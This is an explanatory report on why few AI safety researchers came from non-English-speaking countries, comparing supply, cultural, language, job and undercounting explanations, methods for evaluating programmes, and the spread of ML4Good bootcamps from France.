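# AI safety programmes in non-English-speaking countries since 2022, and what they show about why so few researchers came from there

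## Why so few researchers came from non-English-speaking countries: the competing explanations

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, including harm from people losing control of them. In 2022 only a few hundred people did this work full time, and nearly all the organisations that employed them were based in the United States or Britain. France, Brazil, India and Japan had strong universities and plenty of programmers, but almost no AI safety organisations.

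Since 2022, donors and volunteers have put a good deal of effort into field-building, which means bringing people into a research field through courses, groups, grants and events. They have set up bootcamps (residential courses of about eight to eleven days), fellowships (weeks or months of mentored research, usually with a stipend), student groups and hackathons in continental Europe, Latin America, India and East Asia. Much of the money came from the same few American funders who had paid for the field in the United States.

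The opening of these programmes can help show why so few people had come before. If people had stayed away because there was nothing to join, they should have turned up once there was. If they disliked the field's concerns, could not easily follow it in English or saw no job at the end, a new course would have changed much less. The comparison is rough, since AI safety was growing everywhere in the same years. But the programmes reached different countries at different times, and some later closed, so countries and years with a programme can be compared with those without one.

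Why so few researchers came from these countries matters to anyone deciding where to spend the next grant. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the British careers charity 80,000 Hours, says that the best performers in a field are often far more productive than their peers. A field that recruits from a few cities has probably missed some of these people.

### The field in 2022

No census of AI safety researchers by country exists for 2022, and the best headcount is by organisation. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) used staff pages, publications and forum posts to estimate that there were about 300 technical researchers and 100 people in policy and related work, with a plausible range for the total of 140 to 761.

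The named technical groups on McAleese's list had about 197 people. Three of the groups started in non-English-speaking countries: GoodAI (10 people) and the Alignment of Complex Systems group (2) in Prague, and Apart Research (4) in Denmark. Together they had 16 people, about 8 per cent of the total, and three quarters of those were in Prague. The figure is crude, because a group's headquarters is a poor guide to where its staff grew up, and because McAleese counted another 80 independent researchers, academics and students whose locations the list does not give.

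The other source is a survey of a related group, the effective altruism movement. The movement looks for the most effective ways to do good, and its donors and local groups paid for and staffed much early AI safety work. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* found that 35 per cent of respondents lived in the United States, 14 per cent in Britain, 32 per cent in the rest of Europe and 19 per cent elsewhere. The last group includes Canada and Australia, so perhaps two fifths of the movement lived in countries where English is not the main language of daily life.

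Interest in AI safety seems to have spread further into non-English-speaking countries than jobs have. Two fifths of effective altruists live in these countries, but organisations headquartered there employ only 8 per cent of the named technical staff. The two figures measure different things, and many effective altruists care more about malaria than about AI. Still, respondents in every region rated AI risk among the top causes, and those in the Czech Republic and Sweden leaned furthest towards the group of causes that includes it.

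Training was scarcer than interest, though some of it was online. BlueDot Impact's online course, the main introductory one, drew 450 applications in 2022 and took 342 people at a cost of £440 each, according to a summary of *2022 AI alignment course*. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 123 of the course's graduates later worked more or less full time on AI safety, compared with 18 at the start. The organisation credits the course with only about 20 of them, because it believes the rest would have gone into the field anyway.

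*ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* lists participants by country for another online course that summer, for undergraduates. Nobody needed a visa or a plane ticket to take part, yet 50 of the 62 people listed were from English-speaking countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or Ireland). India and the Netherlands had two each. MATS, the best-known research fellowship, drew people to Berkeley and London. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* describes its 2024 extension as still split between those two cities and a remote group.

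Very few donors funded this work. The largest was Open Philanthropy, an American funder renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts its AI safety grants for 2022 at about $73 million. The FTX Future Fund, a charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave about $32 million between February and August that year and closed when the exchange went bankrupt in November. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, gave about $7 million. The Long-Term Future Fund gave about $5 million, and roughly 40 per cent of its income came from Open Philanthropy. There was even less public money, and the American science agency's $20 million scheme for 2023 and 2024 was open only to institutions in the United States.

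### Five explanations

The supply-side explanation is that few people took part because funding, programmes, mentors and paid posts were missing where they lived. For example, a computer science student in Lyon or São Paulo who wanted to work on AI risks in 2021 might have found no professor nearby who supervised the subject. Funding for individuals was also limited. The biggest funder's median AI safety grant is $265,000, which suits an established organisation, and only the Long-Term Future Fund, with a median of $23,000, regularly pays individuals to retrain.

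Survey data do not fit easily with the idea that a lack of local programmes held people back. Effective altruism was already spreading before the programmes arrived. According to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, the share of respondents living outside the five main countries (the United States, Britain, Germany, Australia and Canada) rose from 22 per cent in 2018 to 26 in 2019 and 31 in 2020. The spread then slowed as programmes multiplied. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024* puts the United States and Britain at 48 per cent together, barely down from 49 two years earlier. The survey covers effective altruists in general, so it could hide a real shift among AI safety people, but it shows no sign of a surge from other countries.

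The cultural explanation is that people elsewhere found the field's concerns, style or backers less appealing, or distrusted them. In its strong form, people understood the field's priorities but put other harms first. Writing for the Brookings Institution, Okolo (2025) argues in *A new writing series* that the dominant idea of AI safety is Western and favours abstract future scenarios over harms that already fall on marginalised communities. *Latin America in Search of Its Stake in AI Safety* (2026), a Brazilian researcher's survey of the region, finds that local debate focuses on bias, lost jobs, surveillance and dependence on foreign technology, while discussion of existential risk is only beginning. It also complains that when American effective altruists pay for nearly every safety programme, local institutions are wary of appearing to serve someone else's agenda.

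It is hard to say how much of the gap cultural rejection explains. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, the critics best known for arguing that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, made that argument in English and largely about Silicon Valley. Culture could explain the shortage of researchers from non-English-speaking countries only if rejection were more common there than in California, and neither Okolo nor the Latin American survey measures that. The high ratings for AI risk in every region do not rule this out, because people whom the movement repels do not fill in its questionnaires. The survey's author also thinks worries about extinction and present harms can overlap. The idea of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over their economy and state as AI makes them unnecessary, sounds familiar in Latin America, which has a long literature on dependency.

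The language and network explanation is that few researchers came from these countries mainly because the field's texts, discussions and personal contacts were in English and in a few cities. *Update to Open Philanthropy's Translation Program* (2023), written by a staff member at the field's largest funder, called the shortage of translated material "a serious bottleneck in community-building" and reported that the funder had made around 40 translation grants worth about $950,000. The shortage was partly deliberate. In 2018 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours had advised effective altruists to delay most translation and instead approach a small number of well-placed people in person, which leaves out people who are not yet well placed.

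OscarD (2024), in *Number of EAs per capita by country*, divided the 2022 survey numbers by population and was surprised to find Northern and Western Europe roughly level with the English-speaking countries. This is some evidence against the claim that people need to be native English speakers, but not against the claim that they need to read English with ease, since most Swedes and Dutch people do. A commenter on the post found that income per head predicts most of the variation, but this doesn't show that income is the cause, because rich countries also have better universities, more English speakers and more people who can afford an unusual career. The exception was Estonia, which was far above its predicted level. Estonia is Jaan Tallinn's home country, and one well-connected person may have a large effect in a population of little over a million, though nobody has shown that this is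 the reason.

The translation programme also provided slight evidence that money alone was not enough to attract people. The funder offered money for many languages but received comparatively few applications for Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese. However, the job required bilingual readers who already knew the field, and the field had too few of them.

Another explanation is that researchers from countries without AI safety jobs move abroad after training, so later surveys count them in places such as London or Berkeley. Elsey and Moss found that 1.8 per cent of respondents in 2022 came from India and that fewer than half of those still lived there. In 2024, 34 per cent of respondents in Britain had come from another country, as had 62 per cent of those in Switzerland. The regional survey of Latin America found no university laboratory devoted to technical AI safety, and concluded that the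 training on offer mostly "feeds people outward". Jobs were also scarce in the field's main hubs. *There should be more AI safety orgs* argues that the whole field has lacked organisations able to offer full-time employment, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that many research fellowships now accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. A graduate from Bogotá faces the same competition as other applicants and often needs a visa as well.

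The last possibility is that the gap is partly an illusion. Most of the counts rely on English-language sources. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, a count of papers by an American research observatory, omits articles without an English title or abstract. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, by the AI consultancy AE Studio, covers roughly 125 alignment researchers, recruited almost entirely through posts on two English-language forums. Safety work also goes by other names. When researchers launched a network for the Global South at a summit in India in February 2026, the session's title included "AI safety research", but the network was called the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). A commenter under *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing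 1.4 Billion People* says that the work exists in Africa but the wider field does not see it.

Part of this is a dispute over definitions. A team at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil built a test of whether language models refuse harmful requests equally often whichever minority group is targeted. The Latin American survey counts it as technical safety work. McAleese, who counted only work on existential risk and excluded AI bias, might well have left it out. Better searching will find missing papers but will not settle which definition is right.

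### What each explanation predicts

Each explanation implies something different about what should happen when a programme opens in a new country, and again if it loses its funding.

| Explanation | Applicants | Translation or reframing | Later careers | When the money stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-side | Many strong ones at the first call, and later rounds fill too | Little needed | Graduates go on to research about as often as those elsewhere, if grants and mentors follow | Activity drops fast and revives with new money |
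| Cultural | Few, or mostly people already in effective altruism | Numbers rise when organisers start from local concerns | Graduates drift towards AI ethics, rights or development policy | Little is lost; locally framed work carries on |
| Language and networks | Mostly fluent English speakers with contacts abroad | Translated courses reach people whom English ones missed | Those who meet mentors abroad continue; the rest stall | People with contacts keep going online; newcomers stop arriving |
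| No local jobs | Many strong ones | Little needed | Graduates emigrate, work remotely or leave the field | The local group scatters, but its emigrants stay in research |
| Undercounting | People already doing related work | A change of label is enough | Publication records reach back before the programme | Research continues on university or state money |

Many good applicants are evidence against the cultural explanation, but they are consistent with both the supply-side account and the shortage of jobs. Only the graduates' later careers can distinguish between those two. A loss of funding is informative when its cause is unrelated to how well the local groups were doing, as with the collapse of FTX. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimates that the collapse removed potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year in expected funding for work on the long-term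 future, including AI safety, and reports that the Long-Term Future Fund was afterwards short by about $450,000 a month.

Several of these explanations are probably true in most countries. The useful question is which constraint, if removed on its own, would let more people into the field. Suppose a hypothetical country has 1,000 students able to do the research, a tenth of them come across the field's English texts, and a quarter of those find the case convincing. That leaves 25 willing people, with no programme for them to join. A first bootcamp with 20 places would fill at once, and a lack of programmes would seem to be the only constraint. A second bootcamp of the same size would find only five people. More money for bootcamps would then achieve almost nothing, while translation that doubled the readership would produce another 25 willing people. If there were only two paid research posts,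 most of the first 20 would leave the country or do something else, however good the teaching was.

A full first cohort is weak evidence, since it shows only that some interested people had been waiting. Third and fourth rounds, and where graduates are a few years later, are stronger evidence. The main constraint may also differ by country. English probably doesn't stop a Dutch student or an engineer in Bangalore, and India is a mixed case because its universities teach largely in English. In Japan, English could well be the main constraint.

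## What the opening of a programme can and cannot show

A natural experiment is a change that reaches some places and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The openings of AI safety bootcamps since 2022 are natural experiments only in a rough sense, because funders did not choose the countries at random. If they had, the openings would be nearly as good as a randomised trial.

### Funders go where organisers already are

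Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) gives a good public description of how a funder chooses. It covers an open call, not limited to AI safety, for organisations that help people into high-impact careers. The funder had estimated a 25 per cent chance of getting more than 40 applications. It got 474 and made 28 grants. The most common type of grant went to career-advice programmes and fellowships in Sweden, France, Israel, Norway, Estonia and Poland, which the funder judged by how many career changes they could produce relative to their cost.

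This is a sensible way to spend money, but it makes the effect of a grant hard to measure, because a country gets one only if somebody there has already put together a team and a convincing proposal. Estonia and Sweden, for example, had already stood out in the surveys of effective altruists. If the number of safety researchers in Estonia now grows, the grant may be the reason, or the people who won it might have managed without it.

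Selection also biases the comparison group. The countries without a programme include those where nobody applied, probably because few people there were interested, so they are a poor guide to what would have happened in Sweden without a grant.

### Counting people outside the programme

A 20-place bootcamp in a country that never had one will have 20 participants, even if half of them come for the free accommodation. The rise in attendance therefore doesn't show how much interest there is in AI safety. Evidence of that has to come from participation in activities that the local organisers don't control.

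The number of applicants per place is the easiest figure to get. Two hundred applicants for 20 places is a better sign than 25 applicants, but the figure depends on how hard the organisers advertised. It is also becoming less reliable. *New talent is coming to AI safety* is based on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven organisation leaders and recruiters. Some of the leaders and recruiters complained of a growing number of AI-written applications.

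Admissions to programmes abroad are harder to inflate, because a selection panel in London has no stake in whether a bootcamp in Warsaw looks successful. But the number of places abroad has also grown, so a country's share of places is a better measure than its number of fellows. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. If a country sent two people to such fellowships in 2022 and six in 2026, while the total number of places tripled, its share would be unchanged.

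Papers and jobs matter more than the opening of a programme, but they take longer to appear. A first paper may come a year or two after a first course, and a first job may be in another country. Counting researchers by where they studied, as well as by where they live, keeps those who emigrate in the figures for the country where they studied.

### A difference-in-differences example

Interest in AI safety was also rising everywhere for reasons unrelated to local programmes. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people who had never heard of AI safety began to read about it in newspapers. Five of the people interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* said public discussion of AI risk was now reaching professionals well outside the existing community. Anyone who compares a country before and after a bootcamp opened there in 2023 will therefore credit the bootcamp with some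 of ChatGPT's effect.

The usual remedy is a difference-in-differences estimate, which is the growth in a country with a programme minus the growth in a similar country without one. This removes the effect of anything that raised growth equally in both countries. The numbers in this table are invented.

| People working on AI safety (invented) | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, where a bootcamp opens in 2023 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
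| Country B, which has no bootcamp | 20 | 30 | 55 |

Looking only at their own country, organisers in A could point to 50 more people since 2022. But B gained 25 people without a bootcamp, so the estimate is:

(80 − 30) − (55 − 30) = 25

This is right only if A would have added as many people as B without the bootcamp. Statisticians call this the parallel trends assumption, and the 2019 figures are a reason to doubt it. Between 2019 and 2022, before the bootcamp existed, A added 20 people and B added 10. If A would have kept adding 10 more people than B every three years, the bootcamp's effect would be 25 − 10 = 15. If A would have kept adding twice as many people as B, the effect would be zero, because A would have added 50 people between 2022 and 2025 without the bootcamp, the same number it added with it.

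The table can't show which of these is right. Figures from several more years before the opening would help, as would several comparison countries instead of one. Both are hard to find for AI safety, and in most countries the early counts would be in single figures, so one person moving into or out of the country could change the trend.

Country B is also an imperfect example of a country without a programme, because its students could take BlueDot Impact's course online or fly to the bootcamp in A. Any benefit to them narrows the gap between the two countries and makes the bootcamp's effect look smaller than it was.

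The effective altruism movement has produced at least one study of this kind, about a conference. Fodor and Tidmarsh, who helped to organise EAGxAustralia 2023, surveyed attendees before the event and about six months after it, and asked the same questions of people on a mailing list who did not attend. Only 78 people completed both surveys, and about 42 per cent of those who answered the first dropped out. The two groups already differed before the conference, as attendees had been to an average of 5.7 of the movement's events in the previous six months, against 3.1 for the others, and had about 13 friends in the movement, against five.

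Fodor and Tidmarsh found no significant difference in how the two groups changed on 19 of 20 measures. The exception was donations, which held steady among attendees and fell by A$1,263 among the others. Most of this apparent effect came from a difference that existed before the conference, because the comparison group included several large donors who give once a year. Australians often give just before the tax year ends in June. The first survey covered the months around that date and the follow-up did not, so these donors seemed to have stopped giving. Without them, the gap shrank to A$341 and was no longer significant.

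The study found no other effects, but this is also weak evidence that there were none. A commenter calculated that a study of this size had about a 23 per cent chance of detecting a change of 0.2 points on its scales, and that it would have needed around 200 people in each group to have a good chance. Most bootcamps take about 20 people at a time.

### The worldwide trend

Where no good comparison country exists, the minimum standard is the growth of the field as a whole. McAleese estimated that AI safety had about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, an increase of 175 per cent, or about 40 per cent a year. (Two people working half time make one full-time equivalent.) A country with eight people in 2022 therefore needed 22 in 2025 to keep its share. The invented country A, which had a bootcamp and gained 50 people, grew by 167 per cent, so its share of the field fell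 slightly.

The trend also depends on the kind of work. The number of people in technical research doubled, from about 300 to 600, while the number in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work grew fivefold, from about 100 to 500. To suggest that a programme had an effect, growth after it opened would therefore have to exceed a much smaller background trend for a programmers' bootcamp than for a policy fellowship. Some of the policy growth came from governments that set up new offices. McAleese counts 50 people at the European AI Office, which dates from 2024. Anyone who credits a training programme with the growth of AI policy work in Brussels would first have to show that its graduates filled those posts.

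These totals are rough estimates. McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, visited their websites and guessed what fraction of the staff at broader institutes worked on AI safety. Some of the growth may come from a more thorough search the second time. A researcher who commented on the estimate objected that it misses people who do safety work in universities without using the label, and suggested looking through Chinese research institutes for more. If the estimate is least accurate outside the English-speaking hubs, comparing a careful local count with McAleese's total will make the local programme look more successful than it is.

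### When organisers change the course

Even a perfect measure of growth would not show what caused it, because organisers often adapt a course to the people they want to reach. Suppose a group in Jakarta teaches a course in Indonesian and spends the first two days on surveillance and lost jobs before it comes to loss of control, and the course fills up. That would be consistent with three explanations: Indonesians had lacked any course (the supply-side explanation), a course about things they cared about (the cultural explanation), or a course in their own language.

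Organisers could test whether a course's description or its language affects who applies by changing one at a time. They might write two descriptions of the same course, one about extinction and one about harms closer to home, randomly assign one to each university, and compare the applications. Or they could keep the syllabus fixed and offer it in both English and the local language. Neither test would cost much, though a small country might have too few applicants for a clear result.

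### What became of the graduates

Following individual graduates avoids some of the problems of comparing countries, but organisers have mostly done it in ways that cannot show what the programme changed. In 2026 an evaluation specialist from outside the field audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp and Anthropic's fellowship. None had published data on any comparison group, such as rejected applicants, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one published a full cost per outcome. Programmes of this sort have received at least $70 million.

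When organisers address a programme's counterfactual effect, meaning what happened because of it that would not have happened otherwise, they usually ask the participants. MATS is one of the more open programmes about this. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of these, 78 per cent thought that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship. That figure combines the more confident answers with "possibly", which expresses only uncertainty. In the same survey, 30 per cent said they would have come without any stipend, and people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are quite likely to have found another way into the field.

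Coefficient Giving has surveyed a wider group. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of its grantmaking staff, reports that 60 per cent of 329 respondents in 2023 named a programme or organisation it funded among the four main influences on their careers. University groups came first, with 25 per cent. This is fairly strong evidence that such programmes matter to people who end up in the field. But some respondents came through the funded organisations, and all respondents knew who was running the survey. It covered people who already worked on these risks or seemed likely to, so it left out those who took a course and lost interest. It also mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, before most of the programmes in other countries opened.

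Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* avoided the problem of missing replies because the evaluators looked up the careers of 101 past participants themselves. They picked out those who did more safety research after the camp. They had to rely on their own judgement about whether these people would have succeeded without it, because they had no comparison group of similar people who had not attended.

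BlueDot Impact was unusually modest in crediting its 2022 online course with only about 20 of the 123 graduates who now work on AI safety. Eighteen of the 123 already worked in the field when the course began. Staff checked the application forms of the other 105 and found that 85 had already wanted to work on AI safety, while 20 had planned a different career or had no plan.

The choice of number matters to a funder because the course cost about £150,000, which is roughly £1,400 for each of the 105 people but £7,500 for each of the 20. Even 20 could be too high. These people had no plans to work on AI safety in January 2022, but ChatGPT came out ten months later and might have drawn some of them in anyway. The figure could also be too low, since applicants have a reason to exaggerate their interest and some of the 85 may have been less committed than they sounded. Looking up what the roughly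 108 unsuccessful applicants were doing in 2024 would have helped to narrow the range.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

The auditor proposed something close to that, called regression discontinuity. Many programmes score their applicants and admit those above a cutoff. The best applicants differ from the worst in many ways, but someone who scored just above the cutoff is probably much like someone who scored just below it. If those just above it later do noticeably better than those just below, the programme is the likely reason.

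In another invented example, a fellowship gives each of 300 applicants a score out of 100 and admits everyone with 70 or more. Eighteen months later, 12 of the 30 applicants who scored 70 to 72 are working full time on AI safety, as are six of the 30 who scored 67 to 69. The rates are 40 and 20 per cent, so the fellowship seems to have doubled the chance of doing this work for applicants near the cutoff. Even a few points may reflect a difference in ability, so a full analysis would also fit a trend between scores and outcomes on each side of 70 and measure the gap between the two trends at that score.

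Most of the data for this already exist, since programmes have the scores and anyone can look up on LinkedIn whether a person works at a safety organisation. Organisers would need the applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the scores this way. The larger difficulty is that the numbers are small. Chance could fairly easily produce a gap between 12 people and six, and many programmes have even fewer applicants near the cutoff. A typical MATS cohort has 100 fellows or more, but some fellowships take only 12 to 16. The auditor therefore suggested pooling the results of several programmes.

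Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, replied that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that being their only route into a job matters less. He added that Coefficient Giving had done detailed, unpublished evaluations of MATS. When another commenter proposed admitting some of the best applicants by lottery, Kidd objected that mentors choose the fellows and volunteer their time, so MATS can't make them work with people they didn't pick. He also expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, and thinks weaker cohorts now could do lasting harm.

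These objections to a lottery are reasonable, but they don't apply to the auditor's proposal, which uses past decisions and, as the auditor pointed out, changes nothing for future fellows or mentors. Speed doesn't rule out a comparison either, since one can measure how long people on each side of the line took to find their first safety job.

A better objection is that the method covers only applicants near the admission cutoff. If two or three outstanding participants account for most of a programme's value, comparing the last person admitted with the first person rejected will miss them. The auditor answered that outstanding applicants are the most likely to succeed anyway. That seems right for London or Berkeley, where a strong candidate rejected by one fellowship can apply to another. It is less clear for a country with only one programme, where the best student may have no other way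 to meet a mentor. The method could understate the programme's effect there.

### From individuals to countries

Most of the 17 audited programmes are British, American or online. Even an excellent study of MATS would mainly show what mentors and colleagues in Berkeley do for people who can get there. It would not show whether a ten-day bootcamp in Lyon changes anything for people who are unable to go to Berkeley.

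A programme may also help its participants without increasing the number of researchers in the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* mentions an organisation that received 670 applications for one post, while posts elsewhere stayed open for months. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organisations lack senior researchers to supervise newcomers, which probably explains why both happen. When a shortage of supervisors limits hiring, a course may only help one applicant get a post ahead of another.

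Who gets each job matters when asking why so few researchers came from certain countries. If a bootcamp in Warsaw helps a Pole win a post that would otherwise have gone to a Briton, the field is no larger, but one more of its researchers comes from Poland. If the post is in London, Poland's own AI safety community is no larger either. A programme could help ten people move abroad, with a large effect on each of them, and still leave no local community when it closed.

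A programme's effect on a country can also be larger than its effect on the people it admits. One graduate who comes home and takes a university post might supervise five students a year, including some whom the bootcamp rejected. Comparing accepted and rejected applicants would then understate the programme's benefit, because both groups gained from it. Researchers would have to follow the whole country for several years to see this effect.

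## France and the spread of ML4Good bootcamps in continental Europe

EffiSciences started in January 2022 as a French student association that tried to interest young scientists in AI safety, biological risks and climate change. Later that year it ran the first ML4Good (Machine Learning for Good) bootcamp. McAleese's headcount for 2022 lists no technical AI safety group in France, although some of the best mathematicians in the world train in Paris. This makes France a good place to see what happens when a programme opens.

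The release of ChatGPT can't explain why people came to the first camp. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and most of the students who joined EffiSciences' study groups that month had already been to a camp.

### What EffiSciences tried

EffiSciences tested the bootcamp alongside other formats. Dana, Ségerie and Berthet reported the results in *Introducing EffiSciences AI Safety Unit* (June 2023).

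| Activity | Students | Result, by EffiSciences' own count |
|---|---|---|
| Two bootcamps | 36 | 16 highly involved in AI safety |
| Two hackathons of its own | 150 | 3 highly involved |
| Introductory talks | 250 | About 10 still in contact |
| Accredited course at three universities | 40 | 5 looking for further training, 2 due to teach the course |

The camps cost about €900 per participant, or roughly €2,000 for each person who became highly involved. The hackathons cost about €12,000, or €4,000 for each highly involved person. Carolina Oliveira, who later worked for ML4Good, told Gergő Gaspar in a 2025 interview that the organisation concentrates on bootcamps because they proved the cheapest way to get people to commit to the field full time.

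This comparison probably overstates the camps' effect. Someone who gives up ten days for a course is likely to be keener than someone who comes to a hackathon, and EffiSciences saw its one-day trainings as a good way to pick people for the camps. Some of the camps' apparent effect may therefore be due to the cheaper events. EffiSciences also used "highly involved" loosely, applying it to people who were studying, writing blog posts or helping to teach other courses, as well as to those doing research. It estimated that the two camps had added the equivalent of 7.4 full-time people who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety.

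EffiSciences usually held the early camps in a rented countryside lodge, with two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees. At first, the trainees programmed for about seven hours a day, going from the basics of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks, to building a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, from scratch. They also learned basic reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, and interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally. In the evenings they discussed the AI safety literature, and towards the end they did small projects. EffiSciences made the camp shorter and cheaper than MLAB, the bootcamp that inspired it, because it thought most of the benefit came from getting people started.

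Of the four study groups that EffiSciences launched in November 2022, the remote ones soon stopped meeting, and their members didn't ask for the help available to them. A weekly in-person meeting at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris grew from a couple of people to about 15. This suggests that a local group matters after a bootcamp as well as before it, though one successful meeting in Paris is weak evidence.

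### From France to other countries

The camps spread largely through people who had already attended or organised one. A group in Lausanne grew out of the first French camp and ran its own in February 2023. Three organisers then set up a German camp with help from EffiSciences, and one of them, Nia Gardner, later became head of ML4Good when it became a separate organisation. AI Safety Atlas' *AI Safety Courses*, a list of courses built on a French textbook, records participants from six countries at a German camp. The first British camp took place in March 2024, and *Experience Report ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp* gives meeting AI safety people from the rest of Europe as one reason for attending it.

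CeSIA, a Paris research centre that grew out of EffiSciences, counts the July 2024 camp in Brazil as the ninth ML4Good bootcamp. ML4Good reached Asia in September 2025 with a camp in Singapore, which had 14 participants according to *Experience Report ML4Good Bootcamp Singapore Sep 25*.

By spring 2025, the organisers were recruiting for most camps from a whole region. That spring, *ML4Good West & Central Europe* (carolinaollive, 2025) invited people from 19 countries to one of two camps and from 21 to the other. ML4Good (2026) announced four more European camps for autumn 2026.

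| Date | Place | Details | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, by November | France | First camp | Dana and colleagues |
| By June 2023 | France | Second camp | Dana and colleagues |
| February 2023 | Switzerland | Run by the Lausanne group | Dana and colleagues |
| Around mid-2023 | France | International participants | AI Safety Atlas |
| 2023, after June | Germany | First German camp | ML4Good |
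| September 2023 | Switzerland | As planned in June 2023 | Dana and colleagues |
| March 2024 | Britain | First British camp | *Experience Report ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp* |
| Around mid-2024 | Country not given | First camp with European Union money | AI Safety Atlas |
| July 2024 | Brazil | With the Condor Initiative | ML4Good |
| 31 August to 10 September 2024 | Britain | Technical | ML4Good |
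| 23 September to 3 October 2024 | Germany | Technical | ML4Good |
| 11 to 21 April 2025 | Colombia | With AI Safety Colombia | ML4Good |
| 16 to 26 May 2025 | Western Europe | Technical | carolinaollive |
| 6 to 16 June 2025 | Central Europe | Technical | carolinaollive |
| 17 to 27 July 2025 | France | First governance camp | ML4Good |
| 20 to 28 September 2025 | Singapore | First camp in Asia | *Experience Report ML4Good Bootcamp Singapore Sep 25* |
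| 11 to 19 April 2026 | Western Europe | Technical | ML4Good |
| 17 to 25 April 2026 | South Africa | Technical and governance | ML4Good |
| 4 to 12 May 2026 | Europe | Governance | ML4Good |
| 6 to 14 May 2026 | Central Europe | Technical | ML4Good |
| 1 to 9 June 2026 | Canada | Technical | ML4Good |
| 2 to 10 September 2026 | Britain | Technical | ML4Good |
| 14 to 22 September 2026 | France | Governance | ML4Good |
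| 26 September to 4 October 2026 | France | Technical | ML4Good |
| 19 to 27 October 2026 | France | Governance | ML4Good |

The table gives the announced dates for 2026. It is incomplete for 2025, when ML4Good planned 12 camps. It also leaves out Italy, which ML4Good added to its list of host countries between March and May 2025. One of that spring's regional camps may have been the one in Italy.

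Like the funders, the organisers went where interest already existed. In 2023 EffiSciences wanted to expand to places such as Italy and India, where it saw communities close to AI safety that lacked a good way to find the most promising people.

### Who paid

The first two French camps together cost only about €32,000. Dana and colleagues do not say who paid for the first one. When EffiSciences was still a university group, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave it $9,600 for its student programmes.

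The same funder paid for much of the expansion. Open Philanthropy's *Swiss AI Safety Summer Camp AI Safety Bootcamp* records 45,165 Swiss francs (about $51,000) for a 2023 camp. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Germany — ML4Good Bootcamp (2024)* (2024) records €53,000 for the German camp, following a grant in June 2023, and Open Philanthropy gave £82,300 (about $105,000) for two British ones. According to Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good — AI Safety Bootcamps* (2025), ML4Good itself received $140,382 in January 2025. That would cover four or five camps at about €30,000 each, the average that Oliveira gave. Good Ventures lists a later grant of £709,496 (about $955,000) over two years, enough for roughly 27 camps if all of it went on them.

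These camp grants total about $1.3 million. More than four fifths of that came in the last two grants, after at least 11 camps had taken place. So ML4Good didn't need large grants to get started, although it probably needed small ones. Erasmus+, the European Union's education and exchange programme, also paid for some of the camps.

The cost per person seems to have risen from €900 in the first year to €1,500 (€30,000 for 20 people). Oliveira guessed that the early camps had cost more, before the organisation had settled routines, but EffiSciences' own figure suggests otherwise. Staff are now the largest expense, and the early camps may have been cheap because EffiSciences relied heavily on volunteers.

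### What 150 applications for 20 places show

Oliveira told Gaspar that a camp typically drew 130 to 150 applications. Staff interviewed about 40 applicants for 15 minutes each and admitted about 20. These figures fit the supply-side explanation, and because ML4Good has run camps for years, they are better evidence of demand than one full cohort in 2022 would be.

Full camps are weak evidence of widespread interest in any one country. The western camp served 19 countries in 2025, with more than 300 million inhabitants in total, so 150 applications would be about eight per country. A camp that recruits from that many countries could fill up for years even if each had only a handful of interested people.

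There were also fewer than 150 serious applicants. ML4Good added the interviews because applicants had begun to use language models to write their forms, which can make them seem more enthusiastic than they are. If staff thought only the 40 they interviewed were promising, there were about two serious candidates for each place, or two per country. Doubling the number of camps would then take most of these candidates, unless the extra camps attracted new ones.

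Most applicants had probably heard of AI safety well before they heard of ML4Good. The early camps took some students who were new to the subject, but by 2026 the organisation was asking for people who had "taken a first step into AI Safety", such as taking an online course or attending a university group's events. This makes sense for an eight-day course, but it also means that other groups have often recruited the participants first, and a camp's main effect may be to speed up careers that were already likely.

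Oliveira had trouble finding highly motivated people outside the existing community: "If we knew where to look, we'd already be there!" She had no complaints about funding. The supply-side explanation, at least in its simplest form, doesn't predict this problem. It suggests that by 2025 ML4Good had enough money to reach people already interested in AI safety, and that further grants would do less unless someone found a way to interest others.

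Language may be part of this. EffiSciences gave its one-day trainings in French, but in 2023 it decided that English-language camps open to people from other countries were worth running, and by 2026 ML4Good taught all its camps in English. The change brought in foreign applicants whose quality impressed the organisers. It may also have put off French students who would have attended a camp in French, but application counts would not include them.

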